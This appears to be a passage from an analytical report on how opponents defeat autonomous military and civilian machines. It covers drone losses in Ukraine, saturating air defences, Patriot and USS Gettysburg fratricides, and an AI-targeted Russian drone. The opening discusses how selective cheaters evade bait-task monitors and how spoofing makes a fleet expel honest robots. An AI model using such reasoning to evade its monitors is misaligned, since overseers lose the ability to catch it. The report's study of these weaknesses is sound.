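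Bait works quickly against a team member who always cheats. If 5% of tasks are bait, there is a 90% chance of catching him within 45 tasks. If he cheats on only one task in ten, chosen at random, it takes about 460 tasks to reach the same chance. If he can tell bait from real work, he may never fail a test.

Imani and Lan (2026) argued in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* that coordinated opponents could combine such methods, manipulating the machines' observations, messages and feedback until the team breaks down, even though no single machine has obviously failed. This is a forecast, and the taxi simulation supports only a small part of it. But it points to a problem with every monitor that expels suspects. An opponent can make an honest robot look false by spoofing its position or obstructing its work, and the fleet will then remove one of its own good machines.

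## Direct force: destruction, attrition and capture

Destroying a robot is cruder than tricking its fleet into expelling it, but it may affect the remaining robots in much the same way. They lose the robot's contribution, and if no report of the loss reaches them, they continue with a plan that still includes it. For example, a drone that relies on a partner to jam an enemy radar will then fly into the radar's range unprotected.

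Most of the evidence on direct force against drones and ground robots comes from Ukraine, where people still steer most of these machines remotely. It shows fairly well what force does to them in combat, but less about how fully autonomous machines would perform.

### Effects on the rest of the system

A reconnaissance drone in Ukraine may film, relay radio signals and shine a laser on a target so that a guided shell can home in on it. Shooting it down can therefore cut off another drone that was not itself hit, or leave the artillery without guidance. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, advised forces to assume they will steadily lose moderate numbers of these drones to interception.

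The threat of attack can also disable a system by making its crew switch off its sensors. According to RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), Ukraine briefly had some success with American missiles that home in on radar emissions. Russian crews then learned to switch their radars off, or to shoot the missiles down where their defences were dense enough. Switching a radar off helps it survive, but the launchers that depend on it get no data from it until the crew turns it back on.

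Drone operators are targets too. Watling described how Russian drones systematically look for Ukrainian drone pilots, radars, command posts and jammers, which artillery and glide bombs then attack. RUSI has named the Rubicon Centre as one of the Russian units that specialise in this. A reconnaissance drone team's radio emissions reveal its position, and the team cannot move quickly because its equipment weighs up to 1.5 tonnes.

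First-person-view (FPV) drones are small attack craft that a pilot steers by watching their video. As the pilots retreat from the front, their drones reach less far beyond it. By 2025, FPV drones made most of their kills within 3 km of Ukraine's own forward positions. Russian forces can find and strike even the pilots who control their drones through optical fibre.

### What a captured machine reveals

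An opponent who recovers a machine can learn what it senses, how it navigates and perhaps what it is built to attack. RUSI's study of Russian air defences was based partly on taking captured interceptors apart. The evidence that Russia's V2U drone may work without an operator also came from wreckage.

Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026) explained in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* why some of this information is easier to protect than the rest. A drone never needs to reread its recordings, so it can encrypt them with a key that cannot decrypt them, while the decryption key stays at base. But it has to run its recognition model during the flight, so the model's parameters must be on board in a usable form, where an opponent may be able to extract them.

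One proposed remedy is to split the model among several drones, so that no single drone holds anything intelligible and a minimum number must work together to run it. Gaiewski and colleagues acknowledged that this would be hard in practice, because the drones would have to meet and communicate. Meeting would also put them close enough together for one weapon or jammer to stop them all.

### Losses of drones and ground robots in Ukraine

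RUSI's 2023 report *Meatgrinder* put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month, according to Task & Purpose. Electronic warfare was a leading cause, with about one major Russian system for every 10 km of front, according to passages quoted by Forces News. The loss rate cannot be calculated from this figure without knowing how many drones Ukraine flew.

Later figures mostly count drones used. The Australian Army Research Centre reported that Ukraine's consumption rose from about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure is hard to believe if Ukraine was already losing 10,000 a month in 2023, and it fits badly with an estimate by OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, or 183,000 a month. It may count only certain types. The 2025 figure is more plausible, but it doesn't show how many drones Russia stopped,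 because an attack drone destroys itself even when it succeeds.

The evidence is better for Ukraine's long-range attack drones. Ukrainian officers told RUSI researchers in October 2025 that when Ukraine sends 100–150 of them at a well-defended target in Russia, about 10 arrive. Data from Ukraine's armed forces showed an overall success rate below 10%, and even fewer drones did useful damage. These figures come from people with first-hand knowledge of the campaign, but outsiders can't easily check them.

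Such rates also change as the opponent learns. RUSI reported that about 70% of Ukraine's guided artillery rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8% in 2025, as Russian air defences got better at tracking and engaging them. A planner who used the 2022 figure in 2025 would have sent about a ninth of the rockets needed.

The use of ground robots, which mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, has grown quickly. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* gave the defence ministry's count as 7,500 missions in January 2026 and 14,000 in May. PoliticsGeo's *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* gave a consistent total of over 66,000 for the first half of the year, an average of over 11,000 a month. It listed mud, lost contact and mines among the reasons robots fail.

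Nobody seems to have published a reliable loss rate for ground robots. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that in some conditions the robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five because of Russian drones and rough terrain. But a soldier described one robot that made 18 trips in a month. To have an even chance of completing 18 trips in a row, a robot needs about a 96% chance of success on each trip. The two accounts probably describe very different stretches of front, and soldiers are more likely to talk about a robot that lasted. A failed trip also doesn't always mean a lost robot, because a crew may recover one that is stuck in mud.

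### Saturating an automated defence

A defence can fail because too many armed weapons arrive in too short a time, even if it identifies every one correctly. Each interception occupies part of the system for a while. If the defence can engage m targets at once, each engagement takes τ seconds, and an attacker stays within range for T seconds, then

Greatest number of engagements = m × T / τ

Suppose that a battery can engage four drones at once, each engagement takes 20 seconds, and a drone flying at 50 m/s needs 120 seconds to cross the defended zone. The battery can engage 24 drones in that time. If 90% of engagements succeed and there is no time for a second shot, an attack by 40 armed drones could end in several ways:

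| How the 40 drones arrive | Drones engaged | Drones that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 20, well apart | 40 | 4 |
| All at once | 24 | 18.4 |
| All at once, at twice the speed | 12 | 29.2 |

The success rate per shot is 90% in every row. The attacker gains by sending the drones closer together and by flying them faster. Their speed is one plausible reason Russia's jet-powered Shaheds get through more often than its slower drones. Automation helps the defender if people are slow to assign targets, but it does little to shorten an interceptor's flight and cannot supply more interceptors.

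Both sides in Ukraine try to exhaust air defences by attacking with large numbers of weapons. To hit a well-protected target, Ukraine has often had to send over 100 drones along one line of approach before sending its cruise missiles or larger drones. *The New Salvo War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tracks 157 coordinated Russian waves from September 2022 onwards. The average wave grew from about 100 weapons early in the war to nearly 300 by 2025.

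A defence can intercept most of an attack and still fail locally. The Royal Australian Air Force described a barrage of 150 Russian drones, combined with missiles and including decoys, that overwhelmed parts of Ukraine's defence despite 124 interceptions. If all 124 were drones, the defenders stopped 83% of the drones, but the other 26 could still do serious damage if they came through one gap.

The attacker can also stockpile drones for a larger raid. Russia limited its launches for about ten days before its record raid of 24–25 March 2026, according to a military expert cited by the analysis site Re: Russia. In May 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that Russia was making about 300 Shaheds a day. At that rate, ten days' output would be about 3,000, and a defence sized for the average day would be far too small if Russia launched them together.

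A defence that survives each raid may still run low on interceptors over months. RUSI reported in December 2025 that Russia was firing interceptors faster than it made them, though mainly those for older and short-range systems, and that it was trying to expand production.

### Independent and shared losses

The obvious way to offset losses is to send more machines. Suppose a mission sends ten vehicles and succeeds if at least three survive, and each has an independent 50% chance of surviving. Of the 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely patterns of survival, only 56 leave fewer than three vehicles (1 with none, 10 with one and 45 with two), so the mission succeeds 94.5% of the time.

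Now add one countermeasure that stops all ten vehicles in 30% of missions. It might be a jammer that covers their common radio band, or a flaw in their common software. The mission can succeed only in the other 70%, so its chance falls to 0.7 × 94.5%, or about 66%. In general, if the shared countermeasure works with probability q,

Chance of success = (1 − q) × chance that enough vehicles survive the independent losses

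| Vehicles sent | Independent losses only | With a 30% shared countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 66.2% |
| 20 | 99.98% | 70.0% |

Extra vehicles improve only the second factor. Doubling the fleet from ten to twenty raises the chance by less than four percentage points, and no number of vehicles can raise it above 70%. With ten vehicles, cutting the countermeasure's success rate from 30% to 10% would raise the chance to 85%.

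Average losses can hide this weakness. In the last column, vehicles survive 35% of the time on average. If twenty vehicles each had a 35% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the mission would succeed 98.8% of the time instead of 70%, with the same average losses. We can't work out how often missions fail from the monthly totals from Ukraine, because they don't include how many drones were lost together.

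Variety helps if each part of the fleet is large enough to finish the mission alone. Suppose that half the vehicles use one kind of radio and half another, and that the opponent has an independent 30% chance of stopping each kind. With ten vehicles, the mission has a 67% chance of success, hardly better than before, because if one kind is stopped, the five remaining vehicles have only an even chance of finishing the job. With twenty vehicles, the chance rises to 89%, because the remaining ten can usually finish it.

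### Robustness and resilience

Gaiewski and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated survey in which vehicles had to photograph every part of a dangerous area and carry the pictures home without communicating on the way. They defined robustness as the capacity to withstand a disruption without losing function or having to reorganise, while resilience includes the ability to recover and adapt afterwards.

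They compared three plans. The efficient plan gave each vehicle its own part of the area, so all of them had to return. In the robust plan, every vehicle surveyed the whole area in a different order, so only one had to return. The resilient plan began like the efficient one, but vehicles that returned went out again to cover the parts that the lost vehicles had missed.

| Vehicles | Efficient | Robust | Resilient |
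|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| 7 | 64.2% | 99.98% | 99.97% |

The last column comes from 10,000 simulated missions, which explains the slight difference in the first row. Adding vehicles made the efficient plan worse, because each added vehicle also had to return. The robust and resilient plans succeeded almost equally often, but the resilient plan lost fewer vehicles. In further tests with five or six vehicles, it lost an average of 0.7–0.8 per mission, compared with 1.8–2.7 for the robust plan.

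The resilient plan depends on the generous assumptions that surviving vehicles need no time to recharge and reprogram, and that the danger on a route stays the same after a vehicle has vanished there. Gaiewski and colleagues acknowledged that an opponent might notice vehicles setting out one after another along the same routes and prepare for the next.

The robust plan has a similar weakness, because its high score depends on vehicles being lost independently of one another. The vehicles visited the places in different orders, but they always took the same path between any two places, and one place was much more dangerous than the rest. The trip there and back alone reduced each vehicle's chance of survival by about a quarter. If that danger came from a single gun that destroyed every vehicle that visited on a quarter of missions and none on the others, three vehicles would succeed only about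 75% of the time, instead of 97.6%.

The plans also depend on an accurate map of the dangers. When the researchers added random errors of up to two percentage points to the danger level in each square of their map, the robust plan needed five or six vehicles instead of four for a 99% chance of success.

### Attacks on robotaxis

Civilian operators face the same problem and are far less prepared for violence. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo driverless taxi. People smashed its windows, and somebody threw in a firework that set it on fire. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people burned at least five more Waymo cars.

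The cars could do little to avoid destruction, because a driverless taxi stops for people in its path and a crowd on all sides blocks every way out. As with the traffic cones, stopping was still the right rule, even though it meant losing the car.

Waymo responded in Los Angeles mainly by withdrawing its cars from downtown and stopping service there. Before nationwide protests the following weekend, it suspended service in the whole city and limited it in several others. This protected its remaining cars and allowed it to resume later, but a few fires had interrupted service for everyone in the area, even though most of the fleet was undamaged. Police also warned that the burning cars' lithium-ion batteries could give off toxic gas.

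### The price of expendable machines

The case for cheap machines in war is strongest when they take a person's place. War on the Rocks, a defence journal, argued that a ground robot destroyed after evacuating a casualty may still have been worth its price, and that success should be measured mainly by the hours of human exposure avoided. It cited a 2024 model by Ukraine's General Staff in which systematic use of ground robots cut personnel losses by up to 30% in the units they supported. The Modern War Institute at West Point presented the same percentage as a result the General Staff had reported. If both refer to the same work, the figure is a model's prediction, which is much weaker evidence than an observed result.

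An attack drone that fails can also be useful. Watling found that Ukrainian units thought poorly of cheap one-way drones that navigate by themselves, because they seldom succeed and are easy to intercept. But firing many of them at a valuable target reveals where its air defences are and uses up their interceptors. Watling concluded that this works only if the drones are cheap and plentiful enough.

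A drone's low purchase price can understate the cost of reaching a target. RUSI put Ukraine's long-range drones at $20,000–80,000 each. If 10 out of 100–150 arrive, each arrival costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million. Each drone carries only a small explosive charge, and the Russians can often repair the damage quickly. A bigger drone could carry a heavier charge, but it would cost more and be easier to intercept.

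Mass production has not met the demand. Ukraine budgeted about $18.5 billion for domestically made drones in 2025 and then added about $5 billion, but OSW estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month when it needed around 2,500.

Operators are another limit, because Ukrainian pilots can see far more targets than they can hit. Onboard guidance might let each pilot attack more of them, but a Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that it made attacks much less effective against most kinds of target. He said his pilots would not use it while they still had video. It was more useful against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas and other drones.

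In August 2026, Kasapoglu described a kit that can turn a ground robot round after it loses all contact and drive it back the way it came. This should save some robots and relieve their operators, though it is as predictable as any other return-home rule. The kit also makes each lost robot more expensive.

Low cost and easy repair favour large numbers of identical machines. War on the Rocks recommended standard controls and components so that units can replace and repair robots near the front. This is good advice when losses are independent, but it makes a shared weakness more likely. A reasonable compromise would be to standardise wheels, batteries and controls but vary the radios and navigation software, where a single countermeasure is most likely to stop the whole fleet.

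## Fratricide and harm to civilians

In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks, and US commanders then forbade the batteries to fire without permission, even in self-defence. Both shootdowns were unintended engagements, in which operators use force against something they did not mean to attack. Iraqi deception did not cause either one, but they show how such mistakes arise and where an opponent could make them more likely.

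### How a system decides that something is hostile

Air defences usually start identifying an aircraft with identification friend or foe, or IFF. A radar station or ship sends a coded signal, and a radio on the aircraft, called a transponder, automatically sends a coded reply. IFF has several modes that can work in parallel. In the 2003 war, coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

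A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the station may have the wrong codes. The system therefore also uses the object's flight profile (speed, height and angle of descent) and location, including whether it is following an agreed route or heading for something the battery protects. A camera or imaging radar may add a recognition score.

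A simple rule for combining this evidence classifies an object as hostile if it gives no friendly reply, flies like a missile and is heading for a defended place. Commanders also decide what to do about objects that remain unknown. Under the order "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile.

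The reliability of such a rule depends on how many friends and enemies are in the air. In 2003 the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose that every sortie passed within view of a battery, that 1 in 100 aircraft with silent transponders happened to fly like a missile at some point, and that all nine missiles fitted the rule.

| Share of transponders that are silent | Silent friendly aircraft | Those that also fly like a missile | Friendly share of objects declared hostile |
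|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1% | 410 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 10% | 4,100 | 41 | 82% |

The percentages in the first column are illustrative, but they show why a small IFF fault matters so much when friends greatly outnumber enemies.

### How an opponent can make mistakes more likely

An opponent can move a defence down this table by jamming IFF signals. He may not need to, because crews may switch off their transponders near the enemy, since the replies can reveal an aircraft's position. Cutting the data links between units removes another way of identifying friendly forces.

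The opponent can also imitate a friend by copying an unencrypted identification code, or by arriving on the same route and at the same time as returning aircraft. This may get one attacker through, and it may also lead the defenders to distrust genuine replies afterwards, which puts their own aircraft in danger.

An attacker can fly close to airliners or drive among ordinary traffic, so that the defender must either hold fire or risk harming civilians. The laws of war forbid using civilians as a shield, but that does not help a radar operator tell an attacking aircraft from an airliner.

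The faster an attack comes, the less time a crew has to check a target's identity. Suppose a crew needs 10 seconds to repeat the IFF query and 40 seconds to ask headquarters about friendly flights. With a minute to decide, it can do both. If the attacker comes twice as fast, or appears at half the distance, the crew has 30 seconds and cannot wait for headquarters to answer.

An opponent may also be able to redirect a weapon towards its owner's friends. Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) reports that a Romanian F-16 shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone in May 2026. A week earlier, a drone had accidentally hit an empty oil refinery in Latvia, and the country's prime minister and defence minister resigned. Ukraine apologised to Estonia and accused Russia of deliberately redirecting its drones by electronic warfare. Some officials have tacitly acknowledged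 that this may be happening, but the flight path alone does not establish intent, as with the Russian drones that entered Poland in 2025.

### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its weaknesses were already apparent in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, stray signals from friendly jamming equipment, surveillance aircraft and airport radars caused problems for the batteries, and computers at first directed their fire with no human involved in the decision. Patriot units later changed to a manual mode.

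In 2003, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of what went wrong.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 transponder before engine start and found it working, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew checked that the switches were in the right position and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

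Shortly before midnight GMT, the Tornado's pilot began his descent. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The Tornado's flight had met the computer's criteria, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The computer analysed features including speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

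The crew sent an IFF interrogation and received no reply. Their Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, but the British board of inquiry thought their absence made the accident more likely. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only contact with battalion headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

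The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed a failure of the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the planning of aircraft routes. The board's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because some transponders will always fail.

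### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

Shortly afterwards, a Patriot battery targeted an American F-16CJ, a fighter equipped to attack air defence radars, and the F-16 destroyed the battery's radar, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. In a review of Patriot's performance in the war, the Defense Science Board (2005) recorded that the attackers had believed the battery was an enemy missile system.

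The pilot made the final mistake, but Patriot had prompted it by tracking a friendly aircraft as a target. IFF would not have resolved the pilot's doubt, because it lets a ground station check whether an aircraft is friendly but gives the pilot no similar way to check a radar. A pilot who believes a missile may be on its way also has very little time to ask anyone else.

### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

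After the Tornado's loss, Patriot commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for decades, explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution failed.

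On 2 April, by his account, radio interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion command post, who wanted only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target and found an F/A-18 instead of a missile. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

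Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different sequence. Two F/A-18s were returning to their carrier when a battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others seem more certain, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

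The accounts disagree about whether Patriot was tracking the jet or a phantom and whether the director meant to fire. Hawley's earlier report to the Army described the F/A-18 as misclassified, which fits Central Command's version better. His later account is more detailed, and he had studied the inquiry documents, but he wrote it from personal experience 14 years after the event. The Defense Science Board warned that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

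In Central Command's version, agreement between units gave false assurance, because both batteries had seen the same jet.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the mistakes to decisions the Army made long before the war. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and operators' training did not cover it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

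Training consisted largely of drills with a correct sequence of steps, which a crew could perform perfectly without ever having to decide that the computer was wrong. According to an Army briefing of July 2003, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly aircraft. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in important crew positions.

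Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. Hawley had described this danger in a 1992 working paper, and a technical specialist on the investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

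The crews had seen the system stop real missiles and had been instructed to trust it. Hesitating before a genuine ballistic missile could have killed many people, so it would be unfair to call them careless. The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that with Iraq's air force grounded there was never any reason to fire Patriot at an aeroplane. He was right, but knowing this would not have saved either aircraft, because the operators believed they were firing at missiles.

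### The arithmetic of rare errors

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were fratricides. With so few engagements, that figure is very uncertain. If each engagement independently had the same chance of being a fratricide, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If it had fired 90 and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements, though the danger to each friendly aircraft would have been no lower.

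The Defense Science Board looked instead at the number of opportunities for error. With 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, there could have been millions of occasions on which a unit observed a friendly aircraft. To illustrate, take two million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error at each:

Expected fratricides = 2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2

If an opponent made errors ten times more likely, the expected number of engagements against friends would rise to 20. With nine genuine missiles still to engage, 20 of 29 engagements, or 69%, would be against friends.

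At this scale, even one error in a million would be too many, because the chance of getting through the war without a fratricide would be e^(−2), or about 14%. For a 95% chance of having none, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 40 million. By the rule of three, testers would need nearly 120 million observations without an error to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

These observations, like successive video frames, are not really independent, because a battery that tracks one aircraft with a broken transponder for five minutes observes the same fault many times.

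Twenty losses are also unlikely in practice because commanders would step in first, as they did after two losses in 2003. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's use, barred it from firing without specific permission. Hawley judged that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask. The decision did no harm because no more Iraqi missiles came, but it could have done a great deal against an opponent who had provoked the mistakes on purpose and kept missiles in reserve.

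### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Many of the same faults appeared at sea two decades later. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's group, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for more of these weapons.

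Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructed the events from the Navy's investigation. The carrier had launched strikes on Yemen that evening. Link 16, the data network that shares aircraft positions among ships and jets, then failed for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some strike jets to air defence. Observers on the *Gettysburg* later believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew had labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown".

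The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that as the jets returned, the watch in the cruiser's control room was changing, a helicopter landing restricted the ship's main radar, and both the ship's IFF system and the radar of the surveillance aircraft overhead malfunctioned.

The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the missile fired at it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

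The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", as quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it directed. The watch did not know that its IFF was faulty, even though such faults were frequent. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* gives a second-hand average of 11 breakdowns a day, taken from an account of the report.

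People decided to fire in this case, so keeping a person in the loop was not enough to prevent fratricide. The Houthi attack had rushed the crew, and failing equipment and poor coordination also contributed. The Houthis did not need to imitate a friend or jam anything.

### Other recent cases

In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait while Iran was firing missiles at several Gulf countries. US Central Command attributed the losses to apparent friendly fire and said that Kuwait had acknowledged it, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. All six crew members survived. The account dates from the same day, when unverified claims that Iran had shot down the jets were also circulating. It does not explain how the defenders misidentified three aircraft.

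Danish soldiers may have come close to harming an airliner in September 2025. While guarding Ukrainian pilots against suspected drones, they fired at an unidentified object over a training area. They initially reported seeing the object about ten minutes after an airliner had passed at 2,800 metres, and estimated the object's height at 150–200 metres. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, the military later revised its report, putting the shooting earlier and acknowledging that the airliner might have been passing at the time. The army admitted errors, but the report does not establish that anyone aimed at the aircraft.

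Ukrainian soldiers now routinely shoot at their own side's drones. Business Insider interviews retold by UNIAN describe troops who shoot at any drone they see, jam every radio-controlled drone nearby, or cut the optical fibre of one that flies past. One soldier said everyone in his unit carried scissors to do this. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. His company could benefit from replacing the drones, and nobody seems to know how many are lost this way.

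Shooting at unidentified drones is probably sensible at close range. A soldier who sees one less than 100 metres away has a few seconds to act, and he may be killed if he hesitates, whereas shooting by mistake only destroys a friendly drone. But Russia can easily exploit this habit by sending more drones, because nervous troops are then likely to destroy more Ukrainian ones.

Fear of hitting a friendly aircraft can lead defenders to let an enemy one through. On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded dozens more at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The next day, two anonymous officials told the Associated Press that troops might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, and so had not tried to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). The officials called this account preliminary,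 and it is too weak to establish mistaken identity. The attacking drone was flying low, so the base may have failed to detect it, in which case better identification would not have helped.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times reported in August that software had chosen the exact object for the drone to hit. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes this conclusion to Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage.

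By their account, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. On arrival, its software searched the camera image for an object it had learned to recognise, probably the propane tanks. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building before it reached them, and the explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties.

The deaths and the place of the explosion are not in doubt, but the evidence that the drone selected its own target, though good, is indirect. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes two unexploded drones from earlier attacks that the American reporters saw in person. Both contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, and Nvidia confirmed that a photographed unit was its product. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but a drone can also follow a fixed route without one. The code is stronger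 evidence. Ukrainian specialists who read an unencrypted module said its code showed training to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks.

Most of this analysis comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in the conclusion. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, judged that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a self-targeting system. Her claim is limited to Russian drones of this kind and doesn't cover all autonomous weapons.

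People chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software apparently looked for what they had trained it to find, so the case is not evidence that software misidentified civilians as soldiers. A more accurate drone would have hit the propane tanks, which might have killed more people. Software could still have affected the outcome, because a pilot watching the video might have seen the student and turned away. But a pilot might have attacked anyway, as Russian drone pilots have done many times in this war.

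### Human and machine error

People make these mistakes without automation. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action (24%). In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

That 24% is a share of deaths and Patriot's 18% is a share of engagements, so the lower figure doesn't show that the machine did better. A fair comparison would test crews and software on the same recorded flights, including friendly aircraft with broken transponders, and count both the friendly aircraft each would have attacked and the enemies each would have let through. No such results seem to be public.

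Dividing the blame is difficult because people and machines usually share the work. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined the Patriot fratricides alongside three airliners that air defences shot down: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. The three shootdowns killed 764 people. Officers on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* believed that Iran Air 655 was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded it climbing. Trusting the computer more would have helped them, but the Patriot crews had trusted their system too much.

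Bode and Watts concluded that automation had left operators with small but "impossibly complex" roles. They argued that operators have real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know what is happening around them, and can question the system's choices. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado met none of these conditions, and the captain of the *Gettysburg* clearly did not know what was happening around him.

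Scharre accepted that people also commit fratricide and kill civilians, but thought that machine errors could be more dangerous because identical weapons may repeat them, possibly causing mass fratricide. A second crew may also notice what the first one missed, though the F/A-18 case shows that this check is not reliable when both crews see the same misleading display.

### Better identification and its limits

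A Defense Science Board task force on combat identification concluded in the mid-1990s that armed forces could reduce fratricide to a practical minimum but never eliminate it. Every measure that makes crews slower to fire at friendly forces also gives some enemies more time to act.

The cheapest improvements are to IFF itself. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warn the crew of every type of transponder failure. These measures would probably have saved the Tornado, but they would not help if an opponent were jamming an aircraft's replies or if a battery lacked the right codes.

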